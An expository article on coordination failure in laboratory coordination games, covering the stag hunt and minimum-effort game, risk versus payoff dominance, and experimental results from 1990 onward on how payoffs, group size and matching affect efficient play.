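# Coordination failure under strategic risk in laboratory games

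## Coordination games and strategic risk

In a coordination game, each person does best by doing what the others do, and more than one common choice would work. The textbook example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where the side hardly matters as long as every driver picks the same one. Economists have given more attention to a harder kind, in which one common choice leaves everybody better off than another but anyone who makes it alone takes a loss. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, mention bank runs, currency attacks and technologies that work only above a threshold number of users. In all of these, a person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do.

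Since about 1990, experimenters have studied this problem with volunteers in laboratories. The participants, mostly students, know all the rules and payoffs, usually choose without talking to one another, and keep what they earn. Everybody can see which outcome is best for the group, yet groups often fail to reach it. A few small calculations show why players need not be stupid to fail this way.

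### The stag hunt

The smallest game of this kind has two players with two actions each. Its name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in 1755 imagined hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep at it, while any one of them could go off and catch a hare alone. A stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter whose companions have wandered off gets nothing. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, ran the first experiment on the game, with these payoffs in points:

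| Your choice | The other player chooses stag | The other player chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hare | 800 | 800 |

Both players choose at the same time. Let *p* be one player's estimate of the probability that the other will choose stag. Stag then earns 1,000*p* points on average, while hare always earns 800, so stag is worth choosing only if *p* is at least 0.8. A player who is 70% sure that the other will choose stag expects 700 points from stag and does better with hare, even though both players would prefer the 1,000 points they would each get if both chose stag.

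That threshold assumes a player who cares only about average points. Many people give up some average earnings to avoid risk, and a risk-averse player earning cash would want more than 80% confidence. Cooper and colleagues addressed this with a lottery method, in which extra points raise the chance of winning a fixed prize. A player who only wants the best chance of winning the prize has no reason to be cautious about points.

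A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Two stag hunters are in one, since either of them would drop from 1,000 to 800 by switching. Two hare hunters are in one as well, since either would drop from 800 to 0. Both equilibria are strict, which means that switching alone costs something and does not merely fail to help. (There is also an equilibrium in probabilities: if each player hunts stag with probability 0.8, the other is exactly indifferent and has no reason to do anything else.)

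The two strict equilibria are Pareto-ranked, because every player earns more in one than in the other. Economists call the better one the payoff-dominant, or efficient, equilibrium. Hare is the secure, or maximin, action, because its worst result (800) is better than stag's (0). Security is a crude guide to what people will do. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of the early experiments, object that it always picks the safe choice. Hare would still be the secure action if the reward for a joint stag hunt were a million points.

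In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Under that belief, stag has an expected payoff of 500 and hare 800, so hare is risk-dominant here. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the idea, compared equilibria by multiplying the losses each player would suffer by leaving while the other stayed. A player loses 200 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 800 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 40,000 and 640,000, and the larger product identifies hare as risk-dominant.

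The same two losses also determine the basin of attraction of stag, which is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing. Here it is 200 / (200 + 800), or 0.20, which is one minus the 80% threshold. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half, so the size of the basin shows both whether stag is risk-dominant and how far the game is from the boundary.

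Dal Bó and colleagues use two games to show how much the basin can matter. In both, two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0 each, and a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets −1. A lone stag hunter gets −1 in the first game and −100 in the second. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the same in both games, but the basin of stag is two thirds in the first and about 2% in the second. In the second game, even a very slight doubt about the other player makes stag a mistake.

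Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) use the stag hunt as a model of teamwork in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*. In one of their examples, a theorist and an empirical researcher could write an ambitious paper together or safer papers alone. Each gets *T* if both choose the team task, a smaller sum *I* for working alone, and a still smaller sum *M* for choosing the team task when the colleague does not. The basin of the team task is (*T* − *I*) / (*T* − *M*), so a higher *T* also makes the team task a safer choice. In the 1992 game, raising the joint reward from 1,000 to 1,600 would increase the basin to one half.

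In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting from mutual cooperation. In the version used in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, two cooperators get 70 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 80. In the stag hunt from the same experiment, defecting on a cooperator lowers a player's payoff from 70 to 55, so nobody gains by leaving the good outcome. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, says that coordination games have no incentive problem of the ordinary sort, since the efficient outcome is itself an equilibrium. They do have what Crawford calls a more subtle one, because the higher payoff comes with a greater risk.

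### The minimum-effort game

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a version for larger groups in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990). Each member of a group privately picks an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone pays for their own effort, and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, which is why the game also goes by the name of the weakest-link game. In dollars, a player earns

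0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

The fixed 60 cents is there to keep earnings from going below zero. For every combination that can occur, the formula yields this table:

| Own effort | Group minimum 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
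| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The empty cells mark impossible outcomes, because a player's own effort counts towards the minimum. Crawford describes the players as a team that shares its output equally and has a bottleneck, so if one member slacks, the others' extra work is wasted.

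If everyone chooses 4, everyone earns 1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays another 10 cents for effort without raising the minimum, since the others are still at 4, and earns 0.90. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents on effort but lowers the minimum, which costs 20 cents, and also earns 0.90. The same reasoning holds at every level, except that nobody can go above 7 or below 1. The game therefore has seven strict equilibria, one for each common effort level, on the diagonal of the table. Payoffs rise from 0.70 each at effort 1 to 1.30 each at effort 7, so everyone prefers the equilibria with more effort.

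By contrast, the most secure choice is effort 1, which guarantees 70 cents whatever the others do. Each further step of effort lowers the guaranteed payoff by 10 cents, to 10 cents at effort 7.

### How group size changes the bet

Suppose a player thinks the lowest effort among the others will be either 7 or 1, and gives probability *q* to its being 7. Effort 7 pays 1.30 if the lowest effort is 7 and 0.10 if it is 1, so its expected payoff is 0.10 + 1.20*q*. Effort 1 pays 0.70 in both cases, which equals the expected payoff of effort 7 at *q* = 0.5. Each step above effort 1 gains 10 cents if the others are at 7 and loses 10 cents if somebody is at 1, so an effort in between is never better than both extremes. The player should therefore choose 7 if *q* is above 0.5 and 1 if it is below.

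With one partner, then, choosing 7 takes 50% confidence that the partner will also choose 7. If two players could choose only 7 or 1, the game would be a stag hunt that pays 1.30 each if both choose 7, 0.10 to a player who chooses 7 alone, and 0.70 to anyone who chooses 1. Its basin of attraction would be one half, so neither action would be risk-dominant. By this measure, choosing 7 in the two-player game is much less risky than choosing stag in the 1,000/0/800 stag hunt.

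In a group of fifteen with the same payoff table as the pair, a player still needs 50% confidence that all fourteen others will choose 7. If the others decide independently and each chooses 7 with the same probability, that probability must be about 95% (the fourteenth root of one half), compared with 71% for two partners and 87% for five. If the player thinks each of the others is 90% likely to choose 7, the chance that all fourteen do so is 0.9 to the fourteenth power, or about 23%. Effort 7 is then worth 37 cents on average, compared with a certain 70 cents.

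Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's large groups had 14 to 16 members, so high effort was a bad bet for their subjects unless they were very sure of one another. Crawford adds that a player choosing 7 must believe that 7 is so obviously correct that all the others will think it obvious to everyone. Doubt about this is also self-fulfilling, because people who consider high effort a bad bet in a large group choose low effort, which makes them right.

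Much of the strategic risk comes from requiring unanimity. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, describe a network that ten people can each pay into, and that returns 15 euros to every contributor if enough people contribute. When a contribution costs 5 euros and seven contributors suffice, paying in is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least one third. If people choose independently, each of the other nine must be about 54% likely to pay. When a contribution costs 12 euros and all ten must pay, the required chance of success is 80%, as in the 1992 stag hunt, and each of the other nine must be about 97.5% likely to pay.

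These percentages are benchmarks for a player who treats the others' choices as independent, and real players may not. A player who thinks people in the same room will probably see the problem alike expects their choices to be correlated, so fourteen partners seem not much riskier than one. There is some evidence that players think this way. When Heinemann and colleagues inferred subjects' beliefs from their choices, the choices fitted probabilities about whether the group as a whole would succeed, but not probabilities about individual members. Most subjects were too optimistic about success when it needed two thirds or all of the others. The 95% figure therefore probably overstates how wary people feel in a large group, though it is accurate about the odds they face if the others do choose independently.

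### Uncertainty about people and uncertainty about nature

Players in these games know all the rules and payoffs but not what the others will choose. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. Strategic risk is the loss a player may suffer because of it, such as 800 points for a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare, or 60 cents for someone who chooses effort 7 in a group whose minimum is 1.

Heinemann and colleagues contrast strategic uncertainty with the uncertainty of a lottery, where probabilities exist whether or not anyone knows them. In their experiment, subjects chose repeatedly between a sure amount, from 1.50 to 15 euros, and an option that paid either 15 euros or nothing. In one set of choices, a simulated die gave the option a two-thirds chance of paying. In the others, the option paid if enough members of the subject's group had also chosen it. The sums of money were identical,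 but subjects could work out the odds only for the die. Both "everyone joins" and "nobody joins" are consistent with sensible people correctly anticipating one another. Players cannot predict by reasoning alone which will happen, because what each one expects depends on what they think the others expect, and the others are in the same position.

*Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate a dislike of depending on other people from pessimism about the outcome. Earlier studies, several of them on bargaining and trust, had found signs of such a dislike. Subjects stated how much certain money they would accept in place of playing a stag hunt, a lottery with known odds and a lottery with unknown odds, all with the same possible payoffs. Most were pessimistic about getting the good outcome in the stag hunt, and about as pessimistic as they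 were about the lottery with unknown odds. The median subject showed no preference for or against uncertainty that came from another player. This evidence suggests that strategic risk in a stag hunt works mainly through players' expectations. That matters for attempts to fix coordination failure, because expectations can change faster than tastes.

### Two meanings of coordination failure

Devetag and Ortmann point out that researchers have used "coordination failure" to mean two different things. It can mean that the players' choices do not fit together, as when one hunts stag and the other hare, or when a group's efforts are scattered between 2 and 7. It can also mean that the players reach an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one, as when both hunt hare, or all fifteen choose effort 1. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used the phrase in the second sense, following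 what was then becoming the convention in macroeconomics. "Miscoordination" is a convenient word for the first.

Inefficient coordination and miscoordination can occur separately, and a group trying to escape the first can run into the second. Suppose a large population plays the 1,000/0/800 game in random pairs, where a stag hunter earns 1,000 if paired with another stag hunter and 0 otherwise, and a hare hunter always earns 800. If everybody hunts hare, there is no miscoordination and the average payoff is 800. If half the population switches to stag, the stag hunters average 500 and the population average falls to 650. If four fifths hunt stag, 32% of pairs are mismatched and the average is back at 800. The average rises above 800 only when more than four fifths hunt stag.

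All of this concerns a single round, but experimenters usually have people play many, and how they group players between rounds matters. Under fixed matching the same people meet every time, as in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's large groups. Under random matching the experimenter redraws partners each round. Cooper and colleagues used a rotation with a similar purpose, in which each subject met every other subject only twice. A player with a fixed partner can choose stag at a loss in one round in the hope of persuading that partner to choose it in later rounds, but has much less reason to do so when partners change.

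Repetition also creates precedent, a shared past outcome that shapes what players expect next. In most of the minimum-effort sessions, subjects learned only the group's lowest effort after each round, so after a minimum of 1 they knew that somebody had chosen it but not who.

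## The first experiments, 1990 to 1992

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported their minimum-effort experiments in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty*. Their subjects were Texas A&M University undergraduates, in groups of 14 to 16. At the end of a session, the experimenters paid each student their total payoff from all rounds. According to Crawford, a student could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, so students had good reason to take the game seriously.

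Every group played the same sequence of games, though some stopped before the end. They began with ten rounds of the standard game, in which each player earns 0.70 if everyone chooses effort 1 and 1.30 if everyone chooses effort 7. They then played five rounds in which effort above the group's minimum cost nothing, five more rounds of the standard game, and finally some rounds in pairs. The experimenters explained each stage just before it started, so players could not plan ahead for the next one.

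### Ten rounds of the standard game

Seven groups, with 107 members between them, played the opening ten rounds. Wang (2025), in *Coordination*, a set of lecture slides, reprints a count of their choices from Colin Camerer's textbook on behavioural game theory. In percentages of the 107 subjects, the choices in six of the rounds were:

| Effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
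|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 23 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 29 | 25 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 35 | 65 | 72 |
| Average effort | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

People started out fairly hopeful, with almost three quarters choosing 5 or higher in the first round and only two of the 107 choosing 1. Even so, the minimum in that round was 4 in two groups, 3 in one, 2 in two and 1 in two. In each of the last two groups, a single person's choice of 1 limited everyone's reward.

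By the fifth round, the minimum was 1 in all seven groups. In the tenth round, 1 was the most common choice in every group, and 77 people (72%) chose it. The same number had chosen 5 or more at the start.

The average subject earned roughly 56 cents in the first round and about 63 cents in the last, both less than the 70 cents that effort 1 guarantees. In the first round, most people paid for effort above their group's minimum, which earned them nothing. The groups went from miscoordination, with choices scattered over the whole range, to something close to the worst equilibrium. However, eight people chose 7 in the tenth round, up from three in the ninth, and each lost 60 cents by doing so. Some may not have realised that the game was about to end, since the experimenters did not always announce the number of rounds.

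In most sessions, subjects heard only the group's minimum choice. In a few cases, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil announced the full list of choices. Crawford judges that this made little difference, while Wang describes it as speeding up the decline toward the lowest choice.

No single principle predicts play well across all ten rounds. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance where the two conflict, so their theory predicts that everyone will choose 7. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, finds that this is right for 31% of subjects in the first round. Without that priority, the theory relies on risk dominance and predicts effort 1 in a large group, which is right for 2%. A random guess among the seven numbers would be right 14% of the time. By the tenth round, the payoff-dominance prediction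 is right for 7% and the risk-dominance prediction for 72%. The groups therefore ended up at the safe equilibrium, but hardly any of their members had reasoned their way to it before the game began.

### Removing the cost of effort, and restoring it

In the next version, everyone earned 60 cents plus 20 cents for each level of the group's minimum, whatever their own effort. Choosing 7 was now weakly dominant, meaning that it never paid less than a lower choice and paid more whenever the lower choice would have reduced the minimum. If all members chose 7, each earned $2.00, and if anyone chose 1, each earned 80 cents.

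The groups that went on to play a version with no effort cost had just completed ten rounds in which their choices fell towards 1. In the first round of the new version, 84% of subjects chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. The experimenters then restored the cost of 10 cents per level. Within five rounds, 84% of subjects chose 1, compared with 35% in the fifth of the original ten rounds.

Misunderstanding the rules does not explain the first decline. The subjects chose 7 as soon as it was free, which makes sense only if they understood that the minimum sets the reward. Boredom or cynicism does not explain it either, because their choices rose when the cost disappeared and fell when it returned. Crawford attributes the contrast to strategic uncertainty. However much a player doubts the other fourteen people, they can still choose 7 if being wrong costs nothing, but when each level costs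 10 cents, the same doubts are a reason to choose a lower number.

Removing the cost of effort changed the reward as well as the risk, because it doubled what each player gained from an extra level of common effort, from 10 cents to 20. The experimenters could have produced the same gain by keeping the cost and paying 30 cents for each level of the minimum. Players would then still have needed to think it at least one-third likely that all the others would match a higher effort to justify raising their own. With free effort they needed no such confidence, so it seems unlikely that the extra reward explains most of the difference in behavior.

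The speed of the second fall is the more surprising result. Devetag and Ortmann note that the efficient precedents from the costless version did not protect the groups afterwards, even though almost everybody had just seen that a high minimum was possible. Plausibly, knowing that others would choose 7 when it was free gave players little reason to expect the same when it cost money, and they also remembered how the original ten rounds had ended. Crawford adds that informal repetitions of the experiment show the same pattern, which becomes stronger once people learn to anticipate it.

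### Pairs

In the last version the experimenters divided their subjects into pairs, and in one case a group of three, and used the same payoff table as for the large groups. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, and others got a new one every round. Subjects learned only their own pair's minimum.

Most of these subjects had just spent five rounds choosing the lowest number or one close to it, but they did not carry the habit over to the two-person game. Among those with changing partners, 37% chose 7 in the first round, compared with 31% at the start of the session. They evidently viewed a game with one other person differently.

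Fixed pairs coordinated very well. Wang's slides give the choices of 24 subjects over seven rounds. In the first round, nine chose 7, eight chose 1, and the rest chose numbers in between. By the seventh round, 21 chose 7 and two chose 1.

A player who chooses 7 while a fixed partner chooses 1 earns 10 cents instead of 70. If the partner also chooses 7 in the next round, both earn $1.30, so one successful round makes up for the 60 cents lost. But a partner who chooses 1 learns only that the minimum was 1, and can't tell whether the other player chose 7 or 1. The partner can find out only by trying a higher effort. A player who moves to 3 and learns that the minimum is 3 can conclude that the other chose 3 or above. According to Wang, players who started at 7 typically waited a couple of rounds for their partners to follow.

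When partners changed every round, the results were in between. Choices drifted without a clear trend and converged very slowly. *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection* (Crawford 1998) reports only two such sessions and describes both as moderately inefficient, so this is the thinnest part of the evidence. Neither session collapsed as the large groups did, even though subjects had little chance to teach a partner anything.

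The payoffs explain much of this, since going up one level raises a player's expected payoff only when the chance that everyone else chooses at least that level is above one half. Suppose other people choose as the 107 subjects did in their first round. A player with one randomly drawn partner then does best by choosing 5, because the partner has a 72% chance of choosing at least 5 but only a 40% chance of choosing at least 6. A player facing fourteen people drawn at random from the same group does best by choosing 2, because the chance that all of them choose at least 2 is about 77%, but the chance that all of them choose at least 3 is a little under 40%.

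The other people are the same in both cases. A player in a large group has to worry about its most cautious member, whereas a player with random partners does best to match the median choice in the population. A couple of very cautious people don't change that median.

### Three-by-three games

In 1990, the same year as Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, the economists Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross published experiments on two-player games. Six of the games contained the same two-by-two stag hunt, with a third action added. In 1992 they ran the stag hunt with the 1,000/0/800 payoffs.

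Devetag and Ortmann describe the third action as cooperative. In four of the six games, both players earned more by choosing it together than in either equilibrium of the stag hunt. But like cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, it was dominated, meaning that another action paid more whatever the partner did, so no equilibrium includes it.

The subjects mostly avoided the cooperative action, as theory predicts, but they did not reliably settle on the better of the two remaining equilibria. This is the paper's main evidence against payoff dominance as a guide to behaviour. Cooper and his co-authors also found that the payoffs attached to the cooperative action influenced which equilibrium emerged, although on a strict view of rationality an action that no sensible person takes should not matter.

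An action that no rational player would choose can still affect play if players are not quite sure that their partners are rational. Suppose the 1,000/0/800 stag hunt has a third action, which pays 1,100 each if both players choose it and otherwise pays 0 to the player who chooses it. Against this action hare earns 1,200 and stag earns 0, so hare always beats it. (These payoffs are illustrative, not the ones used in 1990.) In the original game, stag is worthwhile if the probability that the partner chooses stag is at least 80%. If a player sees one chance in ten that the partner will choose the new action, the probability of stag when the partner chooses one of the other two actions must be about 93%. If stag earned 2,000 against the new action, 71% would be enough.

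### The stag hunt without communication

Cooper and his co-authors' 1992 experiment is best known for its results when players could send each other messages. To measure the effect of those messages, the researchers also ran a baseline without communication, which Dal Bó and colleagues list as three sessions with 30 subjects and 22 rounds.

Wang reports the results for the last eleven rounds, which contained 165 pairings. Both players chose hare in 160 of them (97%). In the other five, one player chose stag and the other hare, so no pair reached the efficient outcome. Dal Bó and colleagues quote the experimenters' summary that "coordination failures always occur".

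This failure was more complete than any in the minimum-effort game, where even in the large groups a few people still chose 7 in the last round. The players coordinated almost perfectly, so they lost very little through mismatches, but they earned 800 points each when 1,000 were available.

### Differences between the two designs

Later writers often cite these experiments together as the classic evidence of coordination failure. Their designs differ in several ways at once, so comparing the results directly can easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

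The most important difference is who plays with whom. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's large groups stayed together, so everyone heard the same announcement after each round and knew that everyone else had heard it. In principle, a member could have tried to influence the others by setting an example. Crawford thinks that subjects in the large groups used the past mainly to predict what the others would do, and that only the fixed pairs tried to influence each other. Cooper and his co-authors instead wanted something close to a series of separate one-shot games. Under their rotation, a stag hunter who loses 800 points because a partner plays safe has at most one more round with that partner to earn any of them back. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that this way of matching players makes efficient play less likely in the experiments they surveyed.

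Dal Bó and colleagues collected eight stag hunt experiments in which players could not communicate and changed partners. They found that experiments with the same basin of attraction sometimes had very different results. Among those with a basin of 0.20, the same as in the 1992 game, stag was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

Feedback also differs. In a large group, everyone sees the minimum and so learns how the whole group did. In rotating pairs, a subject's experience depends on the partners they have met, so subjects in a session share no common event. Stag hunters can tell what their partner did from their own payoff, which is either 1,000 or 0, but hare hunters earn 800 either way and cannot tell from the payoff alone whether their partner chose stag.

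The third difference is how subjects were paid. The Texas subjects earned cash, so a dislike of gambling may have lowered their effort. The lottery method of 1992 was meant to remove that motive. If a dislike of gambling were the main cause of safe play, the lottery should have made stag more popular, but in 97% of pairs both players still chose hare.

Dal Bó and colleagues could check whether lottery payment affected the choices of their 970 subjects, because three of the eight studies had used it. Subjects paid by lottery chose stag 2 percentage points less often in the first round and 4 points more often in the eighth, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Lottery payment therefore seems the least important of the differences, at least for the modest stakes in these games.

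The games also differ in how much confidence the efficient action requires. Effort 7 requires only 50% confidence in a single partner, compared with 80% for stag in the 1992 game. The random pairs in Texas and the stag hunters both met a series of changing partners, but the Texas pairs drifted around the middle of the effort range while the stag hunters almost all chose hare. One would expect this if people respond to that requirement. It is weak evidence on its own, because the Texas subjects had seven actions and a long history with the game, while the stag hunters had two actions and no such history before the baseline.

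### How well the decline has replicated

The fall to the lowest effort level in large groups is one of the more dependable results in experimental economics. By 1991 Crawford already knew of similar findings from experiments by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker. Devetag and Ortmann list four later teams that used Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's payoff table with between 6 and 14 players and saw the same decline: Cachon and Camerer; Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel; Blume and Ortmann; and Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher. Several others found it with similar payoffs and a slightly different number of effort levels.

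Most of these repetitions are baseline conditions from studies that tested a remedy, such as communication or competition between groups. The researchers ran the ordinary game for comparison, so they had no particular interest in confirming the original result. But they needed coordination to fail in order to test the remedy, so they would tend to pick payoffs and group sizes known to make it fail. The list is therefore good evidence that the decline happens under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about how often such conditions occur.

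Somewhat smaller groups usually fell to a minimum of 1, but not always. Camerer's collection of group minimums from several studies, included in Wang's slides, has 19 groups of six. The minimum was already 1 in 14 of them in the first round. By the fifth round it was 1 in 15 groups, 2 in two groups and 3 in the other two. No group had a minimum above 3 in either round, so all 19 could fairly be called failures, although four had not fallen to 1.

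Changes to the game can weaken the decline. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which Berninghaus and Ehrhart ran a similar game for more rounds and cut the payoff per round to match, so trying a higher effort cost less. Their subjects began with much the same choices as subjects in a shorter game and did better later, though not all of them reached the highest effort. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin offered 101 effort levels instead of seven and doubled the number of rounds, and in some conditions players gradually raised their effort. Devetag and Ortmann point out that because both changes were made together, nobody can tell which one helped.

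Replacing the minimum with a less demanding rule has a larger effect. In 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made rewards depend on the median effort in groups of nine. All twelve groups that Crawford counts stayed at or very near their first-round median, and none fell to the lowest effort level.

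## How payoffs affect the choice between safe and efficient play

When a game has two strict equilibria, ordinary reasoning about incentives doesn't determine which one players will choose. Game theorists therefore proposed extra principles for selecting one, but these make opposite predictions for games like the 1992 stag hunt. Experimenters then began varying the payoffs to find out which principle people follow.

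### The rival predictions

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gave priority to payoff dominance. The argument for payoff dominance is that if all players can see that one equilibrium is best for everyone, each should expect the others to play it, and that expectation is enough to bring it about. Harsanyi abandoned this priority in a new theory in 1995. Two other lines of work, both published in 1993, had already arrived at risk dominance without assuming it.

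Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme assumed that players never know payoffs perfectly. Their idea can be applied to a version of the 1992 game that keeps the stag payoffs, 1,000 if both players hunt stag and 0 for a lone stag hunter, but lets the hare payoff vary from game to game, sometimes above 1,000 and sometimes below 0. Each player sees the hare payoff with a small private error. Above 1,000, hare is better whatever the partner does. If a player sees 999, the partner is about as likely to have seen a higher figure as a lower one, so there is roughly an even chance that the partner saw 1,000 or more and will hunt hare. Stag is then worth about 500 at most, so the player hunts hare.

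If everyone hunts hare when they see a hare payoff of 999, then by the same argument a player who sees 998 should hunt hare too, and so on down. The argument stops at 500, where an even chance that the partner hunts stag is just enough to make stag worth hunting. Starting from hare payoffs below 0, where stag is always better, the same reasoning works upwards and also stops at 500. So players hunt hare when it pays more than 500 and stag when it pays less, which is the risk-dominant choice, however small the errors in the payoffs they see.

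Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, analyze a version for large groups. A project pays 1 to each contributor if at least a fraction *k* of the group contributes, and each person's cost of contributing, *c*, differs slightly from everyone else's. A person whose cost is exactly at the cutoff for contributing cannot tell whether it is high or low compared with the others', and Morris and Shin show that, to this person, every share of contributors between none and all is equally likely. The chance of failure is therefore *k*, and contributing pays only if *c* is below 1 − *k*. Making the differences in cost smaller does not reduce this uncertainty.

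Morris and Shin take their example from the economist Lawrence Summers, who asked an audience to imagine lending him $10 each. If at least two thirds of the lenders stay in, he remains solvent and those who stayed earn $1 each. Otherwise they lose their $10. Summers thought staying was a fairly robust outcome, but Morris and Shin calculate that it is not. Each lender risks $10 to get back $11, so the cost of staying is 10/11 of the return, and with a two-thirds requirement it would have to be below one third for staying to be robust.

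Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed how rare mistakes can lead a population to the risk-dominant convention. Suppose 100 people play the 1992 game in random pairs. Each normally picks the better reply to what the population did last time, but occasionally slips. If everyone hunts stag, about 20 simultaneous slips make hare the better reply, and the whole population switches to hare. Switching back takes about 80. When slips are rare, 80 at once are so much less likely than 20 that the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare in the long run. Getting there could take an enormously long time, though, so the argument is more useful for predicting long-run conventions than what thirty students do in an hour.

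### Stag hunting and the size of the basin

To compare experiments with very different payoffs, Dal Bó and colleagues put all stag hunts on one scale. They subtract the joint-hare payoff from every payoff and divide by the gain from moving to joint stag, so that joint hare is worth 0 and joint stag 1. Two numbers then describe any stag hunt. Λ is a player's loss from being the only one to leave the efficient equilibrium, and λ is the loss from being the only one to leave the inefficient equilibrium. Dividing the 1992 game's losses of 200 and 800 points by its gain of 200 gives a Λ of 1 and a λ of 4. The basin of attraction of stag is Λ/(Λ + λ), again one fifth. The scaling assumes that multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change behaviour.

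The eight pooled experiments contain 18 treatments. In the first round, the share of subjects choosing stag ranged from 41% to 91% depending on the payoffs. By the eighth round it ranged from 0% to 100%, so payoffs mattered more as subjects gained experience. Stag became more common as Λ rose and less common as λ rose. In round eight, the stag rate was roughly 18 percentage points higher when stag's basin of attraction was larger by one tenth.

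Payoff dominance fails this test because it predicts stag everywhere. Risk dominance does better but leaves much unexplained. In the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant, 96% and 100% of subjects chose it in round eight. Where it was not, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%, though the 90% comes from a single session of ten people. In some sessions everyone ended up choosing stag even though hare was risk-dominant. The sample is also unbalanced, with almost three quarters of the treatments having a basin between one fifth and one third. Experimenters had mostly chosen games in which they expected coordination problems.

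Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim therefore ran their own experiment at Brown University, with a much wider spread. In each of 15 rounds, subjects played sixteen stag hunts, shown together on one screen, against a single partner they had not met before. Each player always earned 90 points if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare, while the other two payoffs varied. The table gives the percentage of the 70 subjects in the main treatment who chose stag in the last round, with the basin of stag in brackets.

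| Hare pays against a stag hunter | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97 (0.76) | 96 (0.68) | 91 (0.62) | 57 (0.57) |
| 45 | 96 (0.69) | 80 (0.60) | 40 (0.53) | 19 (0.47) |
| 65 | 84 (0.56) | 36 (0.45) | 20 (0.38) | 10 (0.33) |
| 85 | 50 (0.20) | 21 (0.14) | 11 (0.11) | 9 (0.09) |

Stag rates rise towards the top left, where the basin is largest. When stag was risk-dominant, the size of the basin made a large difference, with rates from 40% to 97%. When hare was risk-dominant, the basin had little effect on its own, and most rates were low. In one exception to this pattern, half the subjects hunted stag in the bottom-left game, which had a basin of only 0.20, compared with 40% in a game with a basin of 0.53.

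Averages also obscure large differences between groups playing the same game. In the top-right game, where stag was risk-dominant by a small margin, more than 90% of players in one session ended up hunting stag, compared with fewer than 20% in another. At least near the risk-dominance boundary, payoffs evidently affect the likelihood of an efficient outcome but don't determine it.

The experiment also tested whether risk aversion explained the safe choices, as it could in theory. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, call one action safer than another if greater risk aversion always widens the set of beliefs at which a person prefers it. They prove that an action is safer when its payoffs lie inside the range of the other action's payoffs, which is true of hare in 14 of the 16 games. In those games, a more risk-averse player would need to be more confident that the partner will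 hunt stag before doing the same.

Another 70 subjects played the same sixteen games for lottery chances. A score of 60 points gave them a 60% chance of $35, whereas in the main treatment it paid $21 for certain. If risk aversion had been keeping people from choosing stag, more of them should have chosen it under the lottery. Behaviour differed significantly between the treatments in three of the sixteen games in the first round, and in none by the last. The pooled data showed no consistent effect either, so risk aversion over these sums does not explain why people play safe. This conclusion depends on the lottery method making people indifferent to risk, which is a strong assumption about how they treat probabilities.

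Whether subjects played one game or many should have been irrelevant, but it mattered more. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim took two of the sixteen games and had new subjects play just one of them repeatedly. These subjects chose stag much more often than subjects who played the same game among fifteen others. In the game where stag's basin of attraction was 0.38, 20% chose stag in the last round of the sixteen-game version. Subjects who played only that game moved towards stag over time and reached high rates, although hare was risk-dominant.

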